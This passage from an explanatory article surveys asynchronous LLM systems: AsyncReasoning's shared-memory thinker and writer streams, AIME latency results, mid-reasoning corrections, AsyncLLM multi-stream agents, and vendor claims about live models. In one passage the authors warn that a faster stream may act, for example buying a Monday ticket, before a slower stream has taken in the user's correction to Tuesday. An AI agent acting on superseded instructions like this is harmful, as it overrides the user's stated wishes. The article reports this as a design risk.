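- Novelty is the share of things in the answer that are new.
- Consistency is the average of the two.

If the earlier turns mention Boston, Denver and Monday, and the answer mentions Denver and Tuesday, anchoring is 2 × 1 / (2 + 3), or 0.4. Novelty is 0.5, so consistency is 0.45.

Swapping neighbouring pairs lowered average consistency only slightly, from 0.599 to 0.596. In the fifth of conversations that depended most on earlier turns, consistency fell from 0.614 to 0.602 and anchoring from 0.514 to 0.497. Separating the questions from their answers lowered anchoring much more, to 0.407.

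However, these scores appear to measure the shuffled conversations themselves, not the answers of a model trained on them. Shuffling changes which turns count as "earlier", so it can lower the score even though every answer stays the same. The test therefore shows that shuffling weakens the links between turns that a model could learn from, but not whether training on shuffled conversations would make a model worse at following a conversation or better at coping with disorder.

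The same study did train models on conversations in their normal order, and more data wasn't always better. On a set of task-oriented dialogues, Llama 3 8B scored 7.12 out of 10 before fine-tuning and 6.61 after training on all 54,456 available conversations. Training on only the 10,000 selected conversations left the score at 7.12.

### Two streams with one memory

Fine-tuning for real-time use also ties a model to particular conditions, so a model that has learned to keep pace on one kind of chip may be too slow on another. *Asynchronous Reasoning* (Yakushev, Babina and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, AsyncReasoning, that avoids this by letting an unmodified model reason and reply at the same time.

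One approach relies on how language models store what they have read. The model keeps its internal representation of each token in memory and reuses it when processing later tokens. The order of the tokens comes from position information rather than from this memory, and in most current models only the distance between two tokens matters. Software can change these distances to make the same stored text appear in a different order.

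AsyncReasoning runs two streams of the same model, a thinker and a writer, over one shared memory. The thinker's input is the request, then the reply so far, then its own reasoning. The writer's input is the request, then the reasoning so far, then its own reply. Each stream's own text therefore comes last, where a model normally continues, and each stream can use the other's latest words immediately.

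Suppose there are 100 tokens of reasoning and 30 tokens of reply. For the newest token of the reply, the reasoning starts 129 places back and the reply starts 29 places back. For the newest token of reasoning, the reply starts 129 places back and the reasoning starts 99 places back, even though nothing in the memory has moved.

The writer could easily get ahead of the reasoning. After every paragraph or 20 tokens of reasoning, whichever comes first, the software asks the model whether it has thought enough to write the next part. If "no" is more likely than "yes", the writer waits. The software then removes the question so that it doesn't affect the reasoning.

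These are results on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition. The delay is the total time that a user listening to the reply would have spent in silence:

| Model | Correct, reasoning first | Correct, little or no reasoning | Correct, AsyncReasoning | Delay, reasoning first | Delay, AsyncReasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 53% | 20% | 49% | 1,915 s | 486 s |
| Qwen3-235B | 68% | 53% | 68% | 5,348 s | 501 s |
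| GPT-OSS-20B | 62% | 36% | 59% | 524 s | 148 s |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 77% | 51% | 66% | 327 s | 167 s |

Most of the benefit of reasoning remained, although GPT-OSS-120B lost 11 points. Very small models lost more accuracy than larger ones because the writer often answered too early.

### Corrections during the reasoning

The same arrangement lets the harness add a user's message without stopping the model. To test this, Yakushev and colleagues split each of 500 maths problems in two. The first part was incomplete or wrong, and the second completed or corrected it. While the model was reasoning, the harness added the second part to the request, the reasoning and the reply.

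When the second part came early, the models did almost as well as when they received the whole problem at the start. The later the second part came, the more accuracy fell. Accuracy followed a similar pattern but fell further on 103 maths problems from Laban and colleagues' benchmark, which have about 5.5 pieces each.

This result looks better than the large losses that Laban and colleagues found in conversations, but here the pieces arrived during one continuous stretch of work, so the model didn't have to finish a reply to each one. The test also didn't cover pieces that arrived after the model had finished its answer.

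Putting the correction in three places may have helped too. Wu and colleagues inserted corrections into the reasoning, and the models often responded as if they might not be genuine. In AsyncReasoning, the correction also appears in the request, where the user's words normally appear. But the software doesn't recompute the stored representations of the earlier reasoning, so they still reflect the old version of the problem.

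### More than two streams

AsyncLLM, a newer system from largely the same group, lets developers define any number of streams and choose what each has access to. Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues tested it on several Qwen models, including Qwen3.8-27B, again without training them for the tasks (*LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*, 2026).

They repeated the test with late corrections and added one with pictures. In each of 513 problems, the model started with a picture containing an error, and the software later replaced it with the correct one and notified the model of the change. The models could use the new picture, but accuracy fell faster with delay than in the maths problems. The picture problems needed less reasoning, so a late correction sometimes arrived after the model had already answered.

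When several streams write at once, there is no longer a single ordered transcript. The streams read each other's unfinished text, which produces a memory the model could not have built up by reading one text from start to finish. The models can still use this memory, but it matters how much each stream has seen when it acts. Yakushev and colleagues warn that one stream may take a harmful action before a slower one can intervene. For example, one stream could buy the Monday ticket while another was still processing "make it Tuesday".

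They also tested agents that watch a running computer system's logs for faults such as memory leaks. There were only 34 tasks. These are the results for Qwen3.6-35B:

| Agent | Tasks correct | Average share of events seen before answering |
|---|---|---|
| Reads everything, then answers | 21 | 100% |
| One stream, may answer early | 16 | 59% |
| AsyncLLM | 19 | 55% |

AsyncLLM answered much sooner than the agent that read everything, and got two fewer tasks right. It got three more tasks right than the single stream that could answer early, but that difference could be chance. All of these agents had an instruction to ignore unrelated problems and keep their reasoning short. Without it, the model spent so long on irrelevant details that it fell behind the logs, and its accuracy dropped below 10%.

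Yakushev and colleagues also had models design their own arrangement of streams, an approach they describe as "not yet reliable". In tests based on the video game *Doom*, the self-designed agents did well at first on one task and worse on another.

Both systems need direct access to the model's memory, so outside developers can use them with downloadable models, but not with Claude, GPT or Gemini through the usual interfaces.

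### What companies say about their models

Companies with closed models can change both the model and the software that runs it, but they publish more about their features than about how well those features work. According to Google Cloud's *Asynchronous function calling with Gemini Live API*, function calls don't block the conversation by default, so the model can keep listening and speaking while it searches for flights, for example.

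A developer can't learn from that statement about the product how often the model will report the right flights. Tests by He and colleagues came closer to measuring this, and in them Gemini 3.8 Live often failed to announce all the results the user still wanted.

Even less information is available about steering. OpenAI lets users of its coding tools send new instructions while the model is reasoning, but Yakushev and colleagues point out that the exact mechanism isn't public. OpenAI may have trained its models to handle such messages, or the harness may just insert them at a good moment.

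Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, designed a model from the start to take input at any time. Its "interaction model", released in May 2026, keeps talking with the user while a second model reasons, browses the web and runs tools in the background. The two models share context, and the interaction model brings the second model's results into the conversation when they seem relevant.

In the company's tests, the model beat other voice models on interactivity benchmarks but scored below GPT Realtime 2 on other benchmarks. In a two-model design, one model keeps talking with the user while the other runs a long search in the background. But if the user switches from Monday's flights to Tuesday's during the search, the background model can still return Monday's.
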